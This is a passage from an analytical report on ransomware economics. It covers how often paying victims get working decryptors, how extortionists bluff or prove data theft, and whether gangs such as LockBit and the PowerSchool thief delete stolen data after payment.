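| Q2 2019 | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Q3 2019 | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Q4 2019 | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Q1 2020 | 99% | 96% | 95% |

The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies the other two, on the assumption that payers who received no tool recovered nothing.

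A gang can reliably send a decryptor that works poorly. The groups behind Ryuk, one of the most common strains of the time, sent one after every payment, usually within two or three hours, according to Coveware (2019). Yet their victims recovered only about 87% of their data, up from about 80% in the previous quarter, while GandCrab's decryptor recovered nearly everything. By the autumn, Coveware (2019) was seeing Ryuk and its competitor Sodinokibi corrupt large databases and domain controllers, the servers that manage logins for a whole network. Losing a database or domain controller can do far more harm than its share of the data suggests.

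Reliability also varied among attackers using the same ransomware. Coveware (2019) warned that some variants of Dharma were much riskier than others, depending on who distributed them. Coveware (2020) reported that some attackers using Phobos, Rapid and Mr. Dec consistently took the money and sent nothing.

Coveware believes its success rate is higher than the average victim's. Its *Ransomware Payments Up 33% As Maze and Sodinokibi Proliferate in Q1 2020* (2020) points out that it advises clients not to pay gangs with a record of cheating, so clients who follow this advice avoid being cheated by them. Coveware also works only with businesses, and its impression is that individuals fare worse.

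Screening could raise the delivery rate that a negotiator records. Suppose that four-fifths of payments would go to gangs that deliver a decryptor 98% of the time, and the rest to gangs that deliver half the time. Victims would then receive a decryptor after 88% of all payments, but a negotiator who steered every client away from the second group would record a delivery rate of 98%.

Even an accurate record for a strain can mislead a particular victim. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a January 2020 case involving a variant of Dharma that was then considered fairly reliable. The attackers, who appeared to be Chinese, vanished for several weeks during negotiations. When they returned, they said a virus had made the whole team too ill to negotiate or deliver anything. Coveware thought this was a poor excuse, but decided a few months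 later that the attackers had probably been early victims of COVID-19.

### Why surveys give lower figures

Victims usually report worse results in surveys. Dark Reading's *Average Ransomware Payments More Than Doubled in Q4 2019* compared Coveware's 98% with a survey of more than 600 security professionals by the security company Proofpoint. Among organisations that had paid in 2019, 69% got their data back after the first payment, 22% never regained access, and 9% faced further demands.

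In March and April 2026, Proofpoint (2026) surveyed 953 security professionals in 12 countries. Of the organisations hit by ransomware, 54% had paid, and 37% of those then faced a second demand. IT Brew's *Paying a ransom doesn’t stop cybercriminals* adds that 56% of those who paid one ransom regained access to their data.

Only 2% paid and never regained access, according to TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back*, so that last figure shouldn't be read as a failure rate of 44%. The three groups add up to 95%, which suggests that, as in 2019, Proofpoint counted organisations that faced a second demand separately from those that got their data back after one payment. Some of the 37% may therefore have recovered their files too. If so, the survey is mostly evidence of re-extortion rather than of decryptors failing.

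The insurer Hiscox surveyed nearly 6,000 businesses and found that 27% had experienced a ransomware attack. Of those, 80% had paid, and TechRadar reported that only 60% recovered all or part of their data. That figure is harder to reconcile with Coveware's record because it includes partial recoveries.

Coveware's figures contrast most sharply with a 2025 survey by Veeam, a backup company that now owns Coveware. The survey found that only 10% of organisations that paid recovered more than 90% of their data, and that most recovered less than half. Even if every organisation recovered as much as possible within its range, the average would be at most about 71%, compared with Coveware's averages of between 92% and 97% for a working tool. A summary of the survey by Object First, which sells backup storage, adds that 17% of respondents paid and never recovered their data. If all respondents except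 the 36% who refused did pay, that is more than a quarter of payers.

Both companies benefit if customers conclude that paying is a poor substitute for backups, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove the figures wrong. Ransomware may also have become less dependable since Coveware's early reports, as more small groups have assembled programs from whatever code they can find. And the surveys may be measuring how well the whole organisation recovered, which depends on much more than the decryptor. In Veeam's 2026 survey of more than 900 senior leaders, ransomware victims restored 72% of their data on average and only 28% restored all of it, according to Compare the Cloud's *Veeam Data Trust and Resilience Report 2026* (2026). Those figures include victims that never paid.

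*The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), by Sophos, another security company, appears to give a much more favourable result. It surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had been attacked in the previous year. Attackers had encrypted data at 1,214 of these organisations, and only 2% of that group got nothing back.

But decryptors didn't necessarily work for the other 98%. Sophos asked how each organisation had got its data back, and allowed more than one answer. Backups had helped 66%, while 48% had paid and got data back. Those figures add up to 114%, but only 98% recovered anything, so at least 16%, or a third of the payers, must have done both. Such an organisation might have restored nearly everything from backups and used the decryptor for one old server. An organisation that paid for a useless key and then turned to its backups could have reported only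 the backups.

In Sophos's annual surveys, the share of victims that paid and got data back rose from 26% in 2020 to 56% in 2024, then fell to 48% in 2026. This trend is also a poor guide to how well decryptors work, because changes in how many victims paid could account for all of it.

The surveys disagree even on how many victims pay. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% paid in Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 54% in Proofpoint's survey and 80% in Hiscox's. Proofpoint's figure for the United States was 93%. The figures differ partly because the companies define victims differently, and Veeam describes Coveware's cases as unrepresentative of the market. Still, it should be easier to establish whether a company paid than how much data it recovered, so the recovery figures probably contain errors at least as large.

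### The best estimate

The study by Meurs and colleagues is a useful check because it used case records rather than a survey. Of its 119 payers, 108 (91%) had no recorded trouble getting a working key. With so few cases, the true rate of trouble could be anywhere from about 5% to 16% through chance alone, and the recorded rate is probably too low because reporting was incomplete.

Together with Coveware's figures, this suggests that about nine in ten businesses that pay an established gang receive a key that works. Anything from 80% to 97% seems plausible, because the surveys differ so much from the case records. An individual, or a company that pays an unknown gang without advice, is likely to face worse odds, perhaps closer to the 60% in the Hiscox survey.

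The share of data that a working key recovers is less certain. Coveware's averages of 92% to 97% are the best evidence, but they are more than six years old and come from a company with unusual expertise. They also don't show how many victims recovered everything. An average of 96% could mean that every victim lost a little, or that most lost nothing and a few lost their most important systems. Full recovery is certainly less common than receiving a working key, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

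## Armada Collective and other bluffs: how extortionists prove or fake what they can do

A gang that has encrypted a company's network has already shown that it can do harm, but a criminal who threatens a future attack, or who claims to have copied files that are still on the victim's servers, has not yet done so. Some of these criminals are bluffing, and the others need a way to prove that they aren't.

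### The Armada Collective emails

In March 2016, online businesses began receiving emails from a group calling itself the Armada Collective. It threatened them with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a website with so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't get through. Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, heard from more than 100 current and prospective customers who had received the emails, according to *Empty DDoS Threats* (2016) by its chief executive, Matthew Prince.

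The group asked for between 10 and 50 bitcoin, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000, and didn't seem to adjust the price to the size or wealth of the business. In the email that Prince reproduced, the price was 10 bitcoin, which would double after the deadline and rise by 10 more for each day of the attack. The group also boasted that it could get past Cloudflare's defences.

Cloudflare could not find a single attack on anyone who had received the emails, although nearly all the recipients it knew of had refused to pay. Other companies that defend against DDoS attacks hadn't seen one either. Yet an analyst at Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that victims had sent the group more than $100,000. At the prices in the emails, $100,000 would be between 5 and 22 payments. (Prince also puts the takings at "hundreds of thousands" of dollars, which would mean more.)

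The group could not have kept its word, because it had asked several businesses, over the same period, to send the same amount to the same Bitcoin address, and had told them not to reply. A Bitcoin payment reveals the amount, the time and the addresses involved, but not the payer's name. When 10 bitcoin arrived, the group had no way to tell which business to spare. It could only attack all of them or none, so paying would make no difference. An extortionist who means to punish only those who refuse has to give each victim a separate address, or at least a separate amount. A business that saw only its own email could not have known that others had been given the same address and amount, but Cloudflare could compare many emails.

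The group behind the 2016 emails had a frightening name, and it encouraged recipients to look it up online. An earlier Armada Collective had carried out real attacks until November 2015, though Cloudflare never saw one larger than 60 gigabits per second, about an eighth of what that group claimed. Prince reports a suspicion that the name originally belonged to DD4BC, a gang whose alleged members police arrested in January 2016. US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, instead judged in *The Armada Collective* (2015) that the earlier group was probably imitating DD4BC.

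Prince hoped his article would appear when worried recipients searched for "Armada Collective". Four days later, Cloudflare reported the same kind of empty threat under the name of another gang, Lizard Squad.

Paying could make sense for a business that knew none of this. A business that would lose $200,000 in an outage should come out ahead on average by paying $4,600 if that lowers the chance of an attack by more than 2.3 percentage points. A low price therefore lets a bluffer profit even from victims who think he is probably bluffing.

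### Bluffs by email, by post and on leak sites

Senders of sextortion emails rely on the same arithmetic. They claim to have compromising pictures or videos of the recipient and threaten to send them to the recipient's contacts. In *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) examined 4.34 million such emails that a spam filter had caught between October 2018 and February 2019. The emails contained 12,533 Bitcoin addresses, but only 245 had ever been used. The researchers traced at least $1.3 million in payments over 11 months and concluded that one person or group probably controlled the money from most of the campaigns.

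These senders weren't tracking who paid either, since they reused addresses, in one case across three million messages. Nobody can calculate from these figures what share of recipients paid, because the filter had blocked all 4.34 million emails and the money must have come from people who received other copies. But one or two payers per million emails would cover the cost of sending them, since Paquet-Clouston and colleagues cite prices of $100 to $500 for sending a million spam emails and demands of $250 to $550. The practice continued after their study. Cong, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Online Appendices for "An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes"*, counted 59,906 complaints about sextortion on a public reporting site between February 2019 and February 2022, averaging about eight per address.

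A bluffer who wants hundreds of thousands of dollars from one company has to be more convincing. In early March 2025, executives at several organisations received paper letters signed "BianLian Group", the name of a real ransomware gang. The writer claimed to have stolen thousands of files and threatened to publish them unless the company paid within ten days. GuidePoint Security's *Snail Mail Fail* (2025) reported demands of $250,000 to $350,000, while the FBI's *Mail Scam Targeting Corporate Executives Claims Ties to Ransomware* (2025) put the upper limit at $500,000. A security executive told CyberScoop that he knew of at least 20 letters.

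The letter's writer even appealed to reputation: "Our industry only works if we hold up our end of the bargain." As proof, the writer gave links to BianLian's real leak site, where recipients could see data from earlier victims. But those links were widely known, so anyone could have copied them. The site was evidence that BianLian published stolen data, but not that BianLian had sent the letter or that anyone had stolen the recipient's data. The Bitcoin addresses were new and had no link to any gang, but real gangs normally use such addresses too, so they didn't show that the letters were fake. GuidePoint Security judged the letters fake mainly because it had found no sign of a break-in at the organisations that received them.

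The writer gave no contact details and said that the gang no longer negotiated. The Armada Collective had also told its victims not to reply. Refusing to negotiate can make a real extortionist's demand firmer, but it also lets a bluffer avoid requests for proof.

Mogilevich, a supposed ransomware gang that appeared in 2024, invented victims to cheat other criminals. It listed well-known companies on its leak site, including the games company Epic, then confessed that the listings were false. According to the confession, carried by Cyber Daily, the listings attracted eight would-be hackers, who paid for ransomware services that did not exist. PC Gamer's *Group that claimed it stole data from Epic admits it didn't happen* gives the price as $1,000 each, which the group doubled once the buyers had agreed to pay. Mogilevich also asked the buyers for screenshots of their cryptocurrency wallets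 and showed them to others, claiming to have hacked the wallets.

Epic investigated and confirmed that the claim against it was a scam. The rest of the story comes only from self-described fraudsters, who also said they had made $85,000 from data supposedly stolen from the drone maker DJI but offered no proof of the payment.

Criminals who really have encrypted a victim's files can still bluff about what they will do next. Jigsaw, a ransomware program from 2016, deleted some of the victim's files every hour and all that remained after 72 hours. Razy 5.0 displayed a similar threat but deleted nothing, according to Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*. A victim who expects a discount later has reason to wait. Deletion pushes the victim to pay sooner, but it also destroys the files the criminal is trying to sell back. Razy's operators could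 apply the same pressure without deleting anything, as long as victims had heard of programs like Jigsaw and didn't dare to wait.

"Final" prices can be bluffs too. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues cite a test in which an employee of the security firm F-Secure told four ransomware operations that the price was too high. One refused to lower it, but the other three offered discounts of 17% (Jigsaw), 30% and 67%.

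### What a decrypted sample proves

Hack and Wu (2021), in *"We wait, because we know you." Inside the ransomware negotiation economics*, studied more than 700 negotiations and advised victims to always ask the gang to decrypt a test file. LockBit routinely offered this test. In May 2025 an intruder published data from the gang's management system, including 208 negotiation chats, many of which the victims had never joined. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, analysed the attackers' messages in 51 of these chats and found that offers of a free test were among the ten most common types of message. The gang's standard message invited victims to upload a few files in an archive of up to 10 megabytes, or to use its file-sharing service for anything larger.

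As with Akira's offer, a successful test shows that the gang has a working key, but not that it will hand the key over or that the key will restore everything. A test within LockBit's 10 MB limit could expose VECT's fault but not Obscura's, which appears only in files above 1 GB.

Some of LockBit's victims complained that they could not decrypt their files. The affiliates replied that security software had interrupted the encryption, or that the victims had stopped it themselves. This may have been true, but a victim has no easy way to check.

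Testing more files gives a better idea of how much the decryption key can restore. In *A Cyber-Twin Based Honeypot for Gathering Threat Intelligence* (2025), researchers let a criminal attack a decoy system, then wrote to him as an employee who feared losing his job. They sent him two encrypted files as a test. He decrypted both, but the researchers decided that two files were too few to show he could restore everything, and sent more. A gang has a reason to limit these tests, because the victim won't pay for files it has already got back.

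### What stolen samples and file lists prove

Hack and Wu reproduce a negotiation in which the victim asked to see some of the stolen files. The gang said it had taken about two terabytes and promised 100 screenshots and a selection of files within 12 hours. The victim then asked for a full list. The gang first said this would take one or two working days, but later said the victim could have it only after a deal. When the victim asked how it could be sure the gang would delete the data, the gang replied, "We have reputation and word".

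The samples proved that the gang had taken some files, but not that it had taken two terabytes. The gang had also been running a DDoS attack on the victim's website and said it had paused the attack for the talks. If so, the victim had direct evidence that the gang could carry out that threat. The Armada Collective never gave anyone such evidence. But the gang was bluffing about its price. It had demanded $13 million, and it called an offer of $350,000 ridiculous and told the victim to multiply it by ten, but it settled for $500,000.

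A list of file names covers more files than a few samples, but it is weaker evidence of theft. Meurs and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on deception that an intruder can obtain a list fairly easily without copying the files. Publishing some of the data is better evidence, but if that first leak does the damage to the victim's reputation, the victim has less reason to pay to prevent a second.

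A genuine file also doesn't show who else has it or how the criminal got it. Some sextortion emails quote one of the recipient's real passwords, taken from an old breach of an unrelated website. In one leaked LockBit chat, the victim was puzzled to be dealing with LockBit, because the attack had come from a different gang, RansomHub. The affiliate explained that he had changed gangs and brought the data with him. A criminal with a copy of old data could tell a similar story without having broken into anything.

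A gang can also lose the ransom by giving honest proof. Meurs and colleagues describe six Dutch cases in which attackers claimed to have stolen data. In four of them, the attackers offered no evidence and the victims did not believe them. Two of these victims paid anyway because their backups were inadequate. The other two refused, and the attackers published nothing. This suggests the attackers were bluffing but doesn't prove it, because gangs sometimes choose to publish only the data of large organisations.

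In the other two cases the attackers sent a list of files. One victim had working backups but saw that the attackers had its customers' data, and paid to keep it private. The other decided from the list that the files weren't important and refused to pay, and the gang published them. A gang that withholds its list until after payment, as the one in Hack and Wu's transcript did, avoids the risk that the victim will see the files aren't worth paying for. The victim has to guess what was stolen and may fear the worst.

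### When a liar can pass as a thief

An extortionist who failed to copy any data has an obvious reason to say he succeeded. In the Dutch cases, demands after negotiation averaged about €1.8 million when the attackers appeared to have taken data, and €135,000 when they did not. Part of this gap probably arises because gangs put more effort into extorting richer victims.

Meurs and colleagues use a signalling game to show when an extortionist can get away with bluffing. A criminal has tried to copy a victim's data, and only he knows whether he succeeded. The victim knows only that such attempts succeed with probability α. The criminal sets a ransom and decides whether to send evidence of theft, such as a file list. Providing evidence takes a real thief time and effort, k<sub>D</sub>. It takes a liar more, k<sub>N</sub>, because he has to fake it. The victim then pays or refuses, without haggling.

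The most a victim will pay depends on V, the extra cost of recovering without the criminal's help; T, the harm that publication would do; and L, the legal and other cost of paying a ransom. If she is sure that the criminal has no data, she will pay up to V − L. If she is sure that he has it, she will pay up to V + T − L. If she can't tell, she will multiply the harm by α, the probability she assigns to his having the data, and pay up to V + αT − L.

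Suppose that V is greater than L, and that thieves and liars both send evidence. The evidence then tells the victim nothing, and she pays either of them V + αT − L. A liar who sent none would give himself away and collect only V − L. Faking the evidence therefore earns him an extra αT, and he will do it if

αT > k<sub>N</sub>.

Bluffing therefore becomes more attractive as real thefts become more common and victims have more to fear from publication. But if faking evidence costs more than T, no liar will attempt it, even if the victim would believe him completely, so she can trust any evidence she receives. Thieves will still send evidence as long as it costs them less than T.

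In other cases nobody sends evidence. A thief who already benefits from the victim's suspicion can raise the ransom by only (1 − α)T if he proves the theft, so he won't prove it if doing so costs more than that. When L is greater than V, encryption alone won't make the victim pay. She may then pay only if she sees convincing evidence, or she may refuse even then.

To find the most realistic outcome, Meurs and colleagues used rough values based on the Dutch cases (α = 0.6, T = L = 10, V = 20) and assumed that evidence is cheap to send. In the most likely outcome, criminals claim to have data whether or not they do. With these values, a criminal who has no data can pass as one who does if faking the evidence costs him less than 6.

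A gang's past thefts raise the victim's estimate of α, which makes the gang's later bluffs more believable. In some of the cases, incident responders found no trace of data theft but warned that the gang was well known for it. Such a warning is reasonable, but it would also help a gang that had failed to copy anything.

### How making lies costlier can help criminals

Meurs and colleagues show that making evidence of data theft harder to fake, for example by keeping better records of what leaves a network, can increase criminals' profits. In their example α is 0.6, T is 6, V is 7 and L is 5, and real evidence costs a thief 1. The table compares a cheap fake with an expensive one and excludes the cost of the attack.

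| | A fake costs 2.5 | A fake costs 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends evidence | Thieves and liars | Thieves only |
| Ransom a thief collects | 5.6 | 8 |
| Ransom a liar or failed thief collects | 5.6 | 2 |
| Average ransom | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Average spent on evidence | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Average profit | 4.0 | 5.0 |

(Meurs and colleagues give the profits as 3.95 and 4.95, after small deductions.)

When faking becomes too expensive, victims can believe real thieves and pay them more. They pay less to criminals who have nothing, which offsets the increase and keeps the average ransom at 5.6. The criminals' profit rises by 1 only because they no longer waste effort on fakes.

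Making fakes more expensive also gives criminals more reason to steal data. With cheap fakes, a criminal who has the data earns 4.6 after paying for his evidence and a liar earns 3.1, a difference of 1.5. With expensive fakes, they earn 7 and 2, a difference of 5.

The remedy backfires only if it is strong enough to stop the lying. If the cost of a fake rose from 2.5 to 3.5, liars would still send evidence, and criminals' average profit would fall by 0.4. The model also simplifies a lot. Victims pay in both columns of the table, whereas only about 28% paid in the Dutch cases. The model also assumes that victims know how often theft succeeds, which few real victims could know.

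Meurs and colleagues have more confidence in measures that make theft less likely to succeed. If α in their example fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the most criminals could collect on average would fall from 5.6 to 3.8, whatever evidence they sent. Companies can plant decoy files that raise an alarm when copied, or mix large amounts of fake data with the real data so that a thief is less likely to leave with anything valuable.

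## LockBit and PowerSchool: whether stolen data is deleted after payment

A victim can test a decryptor and ask a thief for samples of stolen files, but it cannot check that the files have been deleted. It learns that a gang kept them only if they turn up again or if somebody gets into the gang's systems. In February 2024 police got into the systems of LockBit, which had carried out a quarter of the previous year's ransomware attacks, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*.

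### How LockBit built its name

LockBit opened its leak site in 2020. Its administrator, who called himself LockBitSupp, gave interviews and paid people $1,000 to get tattoos of the gang's logo. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* reports that he grew more outspoken after the Colonial Pipeline attack, when other gangs went quiet. A victim who looked up LockBit would find a gang that had operated for years and seemed to want to continue.

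He also courted affiliates. Under most ransomware brands, the victim pays the operators, and the affiliate has to trust them to pass on his 80%. LockBit let affiliates collect the whole ransom and send on 20%, while the operators withheld the decryptor until they received their commission. This gave each side leverage over the other while the victim still needed a key, but neither had similar control over the other's copy of the stolen data.

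LockBit's operators could expel an affiliate who misbehaved. In December 2022, after an attack on a children's hospital in Toronto, they apologised, supplied a free decryptor and announced that they had blocked the attacker for breaking their rules. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that he remained an affiliate until the police intervened. He went on to build 127 attacks, negotiate with 50 victims and collect several ransoms.

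LockBit's threats were also less dependable than they looked. Analyst1's *Ransomware Diaries* reported that the gang often couldn't publish the data it had stolen and relied on its public reputation to make victims pay anyway. A later study, *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0’s Extortion Lifecycle* (Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues, 2025), gives this some support. The researchers checked the leak site every six hours for 532 days and saw LockBit mark 1,728 victims as published. The separate site where the gang kept leaked files listed only about 708 victims, a number that hardly changed in more than a year. Some files may have been elsewhere, and the researchers didn't download any to check.

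### What the police found on LockBit's servers

On 20 February 2024 the National Crime Agency (NCA), working with the FBI and police from nine other countries, announced that it had taken control of LockBit's systems. "Some of the data" on those systems belonged to victims who had paid a ransom, according to the NCA's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*. In May, after further investigation, the NCA said that LockBit "did not routinely delete stolen data once a ransom was paid".

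American officials made a stronger claim. According to Krebs on Security (2024), they said that LockBit had never deleted victims' data, whether or not the victims paid. The US Department of Justice alleged in an indictment that the gang's leader, whom it named as the Russian national Dmitry Khoroshev, had kept copies after falsely promising deletion. (LockBitSupp denied being Khoroshev.)

The NCA's wording is the safer guide because it is consistent with LockBit having deleted some victims' files. Max Smeets, a researcher whom the NCA gave supervised access to the seized data, similarly found that LockBit often broke its promise to delete, according to Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect*. None of these statements includes the number of paying victims whose data the police found, or any allegation that LockBit published or sold that data.

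The finding concerns only LockBit, which had unusually good reasons to keep its word. The US Department of Justice alleges that Khoroshev personally received at least $100 million from his share of the ransoms. A gang that expected to operate for less time would have less to lose by keeping data. It might still delete files out of caution, since stolen data is evidence against whoever holds it, but that risk evidently didn't persuade LockBit.

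Before the seizure, many lawyers and incident responders had advised clients to pay LockBit. They reasoned that its income depended on keeping its promises, and they had rarely seen a paying victim's data released. Coveware now says that victims "were paying for a result that was never actually delivered", and that it took years to find this out. The advisers may have been right that such data was rarely released, since a gang can keep data without using it. Smeets found that LockBit's affiliates had too many victims to spend time searching the stolen files for compromising material, which may partly explain why the retained data caused so little visible trouble.

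Coveware had warned in late 2020 that gangs broke these promises, and it listed examples it had seen or heard of. Within weeks of being paid, Sodinokibi had threatened victims again with publication of the same data. Netwalker and Mespinoza had published the data of companies that had paid to prevent it, and Conti had offered fake files as proof of deletion. Maze and related gangs had sometimes posted data, by accident or on purpose, before the victim knew of the theft. The list shows that several leading gangs cheated, but Coveware did not say how often.

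### LockBit's affiliates and their victims

In practice, any one of more than a hundred affiliates could be the person making LockBit's promises to a victim. The NCA identified 194 affiliates up to February 2024, of whom 148 had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims. Of those 119, 39 had apparently never received a ransom, which leaves 80 who had, the figure Smeets also gives. At least 2,110 victims negotiated to some extent. The NCA also found numerous cases in which the decryptor failed after payment and neither the affiliate nor LockBit would help.

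LockBit tried to recover by setting up a new leak site within days and, in May 2024, relisting many earlier victims to make itself look busy. A database that an intruder leaked in May 2025, covering December 2024 to April 2025, shows that this went poorly. Gray and colleagues confirmed 118 victims in it, of whom 81 negotiated and 18 paid. The payments totaled about $2.5 million, including one ransom of roughly $2 million. Smeets counted only eight payments in the same period. The higher count seems better supported, because Gray and colleagues matched each payment to a transaction on the Bitcoin blockchain.

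Gray and colleagues also report that LockBit's rate of turning attacks into payments fell from 54% to 11.5%, but the two percentages appear to measure different things. The 54% matches the 80 affiliates who received a ransom out of the 148 who built attacks, while the 11.5% is 18 payments from 156 targeted companies. If every affiliate attacked fifty companies and was paid once, the rate would be 100% by the first measure and 2% by the second. If the 18 payments went to different affiliates, the share of affiliates who were paid fell only from 54% to 33% (18 of the 54 who built attacks in the later period).

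It is also hard to tell how much of LockBit's decline came from exposure of its lies. Smeets thinks the reputational damage was decisive, but the police had also seized LockBit's servers and arrested affiliates, and in May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned Khoroshev, which made paying LockBit legally risky. Victims did become more hesitant. Before the seizure, Pa Pa and colleagues often saw LockBit remove victims from its countdown more than ten days before the deadline, which they take as a sign of early payment. Afterwards, nearly all such removals came in the last five days.

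### PowerSchool and the video

In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen login to copy records from PowerSchool, whose software holds information on tens of millions of schoolchildren, mostly in North America. The records included names and addresses, and for some people Social Security numbers or medical details. PowerSchool paid a ransom and received a video that appeared to show the thief deleting the files. In January it told schools that it believed the data had been deleted and that nobody had made further copies.

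In May 2025 someone began sending ransom demands to individual school districts, including Toronto's and several in North Carolina. PowerSchool said this didn't seem to be a new breach, because the samples of data matched what the thief had taken in December. It defended the payment as its best chance of keeping the data private, but acknowledged there had always been a risk the thief would not delete it.

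Later that month Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, agreed to plead guilty over the theft and the original demand, which prosecutors put at about $2.85 million. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison in October. The charges did not establish who had written to the schools. It could have been Lane, an accomplice or someone who got a copy of the data from one of them.

PowerSchool could not rely on an established gang's reputation, only on the video, which could at best show that the copy on the screen had been deleted. The new demands also went to school districts rather than to PowerSchool. PowerSchool had paid to keep the data private on behalf of thousands of districts, but each had its own pupils to protect and could be extorted separately. A thief who has robbed a supplier can therefore break his promise by extorting its customers, without approaching the supplier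 again.

A child's date of birth and Social Security number will be as useful to a fraudster in ten years as they were in 2024, so a four-month delay did little to protect the children.

### Klue, Icarus and a second gang

PowerSchool's thief may have lied about deleting the data. In June 2026, a gang seems to have lost control of stolen data that it may have meant to delete as promised.

The gang, a newcomer called Icarus, had broken into Klue, a market intelligence company, and taken sales records it managed for its customers, including price quotes and notes on dealings with clients. On 24 June Klue told customers that it was in contact with Icarus, which had said it was taking steps to delete the data. Reports soon emerged that Icarus had been hacked. Another group posted data that appeared to come from Klue's customers and demanded its own ransom, according to Veeam.

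Coveware says only that a payment was "purportedly" made, and it is not clear when the other group got its copy. If that group got it before Icarus deleted anything, Icarus could have kept its word and erased every file it had without making Klue's customers any safer.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

An examiner can prove that a small device has wiped its memory by sending it enough random data to fill the memory completely, then asking for that data back. If the device returns the data correctly, it had no room to keep the old contents. This works only if the examiner knows exactly how much storage the device has. A criminal can always have another disk, so no video, log or screenshot from one machine can rule out a copy on another.

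Several people usually have the chance to copy the stolen data. An affiliate steals the files and may keep them when he changes gangs, as one did when he took his data from RansomHub to LockBit. Investigators found the data of LockBit's paying victims either on the gang's own servers or on file-sharing services such as Mega, according to DAC Beachcroft's *LockBit Locked down*. The operators, the person who sold access to the network and any gang that hacks them may have copies too. In 2024, the operators of one brand could not have deleted Change Healthcare's data because an affiliate still held it.

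The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies and with time. Suppose that each copy has a 5% chance per year of leaking, whether through sale, theft or carelessness, and that these chances are independent. A single copy would have a 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%, chance of staying private for five years. For three copies, the chance that all stay private would be 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or 46%. Even if the negotiator held one of the three and could be trusted completely, the other two could still leak.

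Veeam quotes Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, as saying to "be very careful with the word 'delete'". He suggests that boards ask instead whether payment would meaningfully change the probability, timing or severity of future harm.

### What surveys of repeat extortion measure

Surveys can't give the probability that a payer's data will get out, and the figures for repeat extortion differ greatly. The rate was 7.6% of payers in the case records of Meurs and colleagues and 37% in Proofpoint's 2026 survey, while Veeam reports that 69% of those who paid in its 2025 survey had been attacked more than once.

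The 69% figure is the least informative about broken promises because it includes attacks by unrelated gangs and, as worded, could include attacks that came before the payment. It also can't show that paying invites further attacks. A company with weak defences is likely to suffer several attacks whether or not it pays, so the same figure is needed for organisations that refused to pay.

Proofpoint's definition is closer to re-extortion, but it still covers several situations. LockBit routinely demanded separate payments for the key and for deleting the data, according to Krebs on Security. A victim who paid for the key and was then asked to pay for deletion might well report a second demand, although LockBit would have broken no promise. Other respondents may have had to pay more before they received a working key. To measure broken deletion promises, researchers would have to ask victims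 who paid for deletion whether anyone had used the same stolen data again afterwards.

### The case for paying anyway

A company may not care whether a gang deletes its data, so long as the gang doesn't publish it. Veeam, which generally advises against paying, accepts that payment may reduce the risk of release in the short or medium term. This could be worth a great deal to a company during a merger or lawsuit, when its secrets will matter much less in a year.

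The gang also has a better reason to keep this promise. If it publishes a paying victim's data on its leak site, everyone can see it under the gang's own name, so the chance of detection in the repeated game is close to 1. LockBit's conduct fits this, since it kept the data of victims who paid, but the advisers' clients had rarely seen theirs published.

Refusing to pay often leads to publication. Of 981 victims that Pa Pa and colleagues first saw with a countdown running, LockBit marked 853 (87%) as published. It removed another 83 (8.5%) before the deadline for reasons unconnected with the police seizure. Some of these had probably paid, but a removal is poor evidence of payment. In February 2024, LockBit took down its listing for Fulton County, Georgia, and claimed the county had paid. The county said nobody had, and experts quoted by Krebs on Security thought LockBit had probably lost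 the data in the seizure.

Suppose publication would cost a company $3 million beyond what the theft has already cost, and paying would cut the chance of publication from 87% to 25%. Paying is then worth 62% of $3 million, or $1.86 million, even if the gang never deletes a file. If publication would add only $500,000, paying is worth $310,000. The decision therefore depends more on how much extra harm publication would do than on the gang's honesty.

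For many companies, that extra harm is smaller than it appears. They usually have to notify regulators and the people affected once data is stolen, and Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) points out that payment rarely removes this duty. Customers who have been notified already know about the breach and can sue over it.

Paying also doesn't seem to keep a company out of the news, which a gang can't control even if it promises to. Smeets compared press coverage of 100 companies that had paid with coverage of 100 that had refused, and found that those that paid were more likely to have been written about. He describes this as an initial finding. It doesn't show that paying causes publicity, because the companies that paid may have suffered worse attacks, which would have attracted reporters anyway.

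The case for paying is therefore strongest when the stolen secret will quickly lose its value and few outsiders would otherwise hear of the theft. It is weakest for records like PowerSchool's, which stay sensitive for decades and whose theft the company had to disclose anyway.

### Fewer payments, and some very large ones

Victims have become much less willing to pay to keep stolen data from being published. In early 2021, the CL0P gang stole data from more than 100 organisations through a file-transfer product. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of them paid. At the time, victims had little confidence they could work out what a thief had taken, and many saw payment as a practical way to end the problem.

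Security Affairs' *Ransomware payments hit record low* gives Coveware's payment rate for victims of theft without encryption as 19% in the third quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 that rate had fallen to 15%, the lowest on record, while the rate across all of Coveware's cases was 19%. Both rates rose slightly in the following quarter, which Coveware regards as normal variation.

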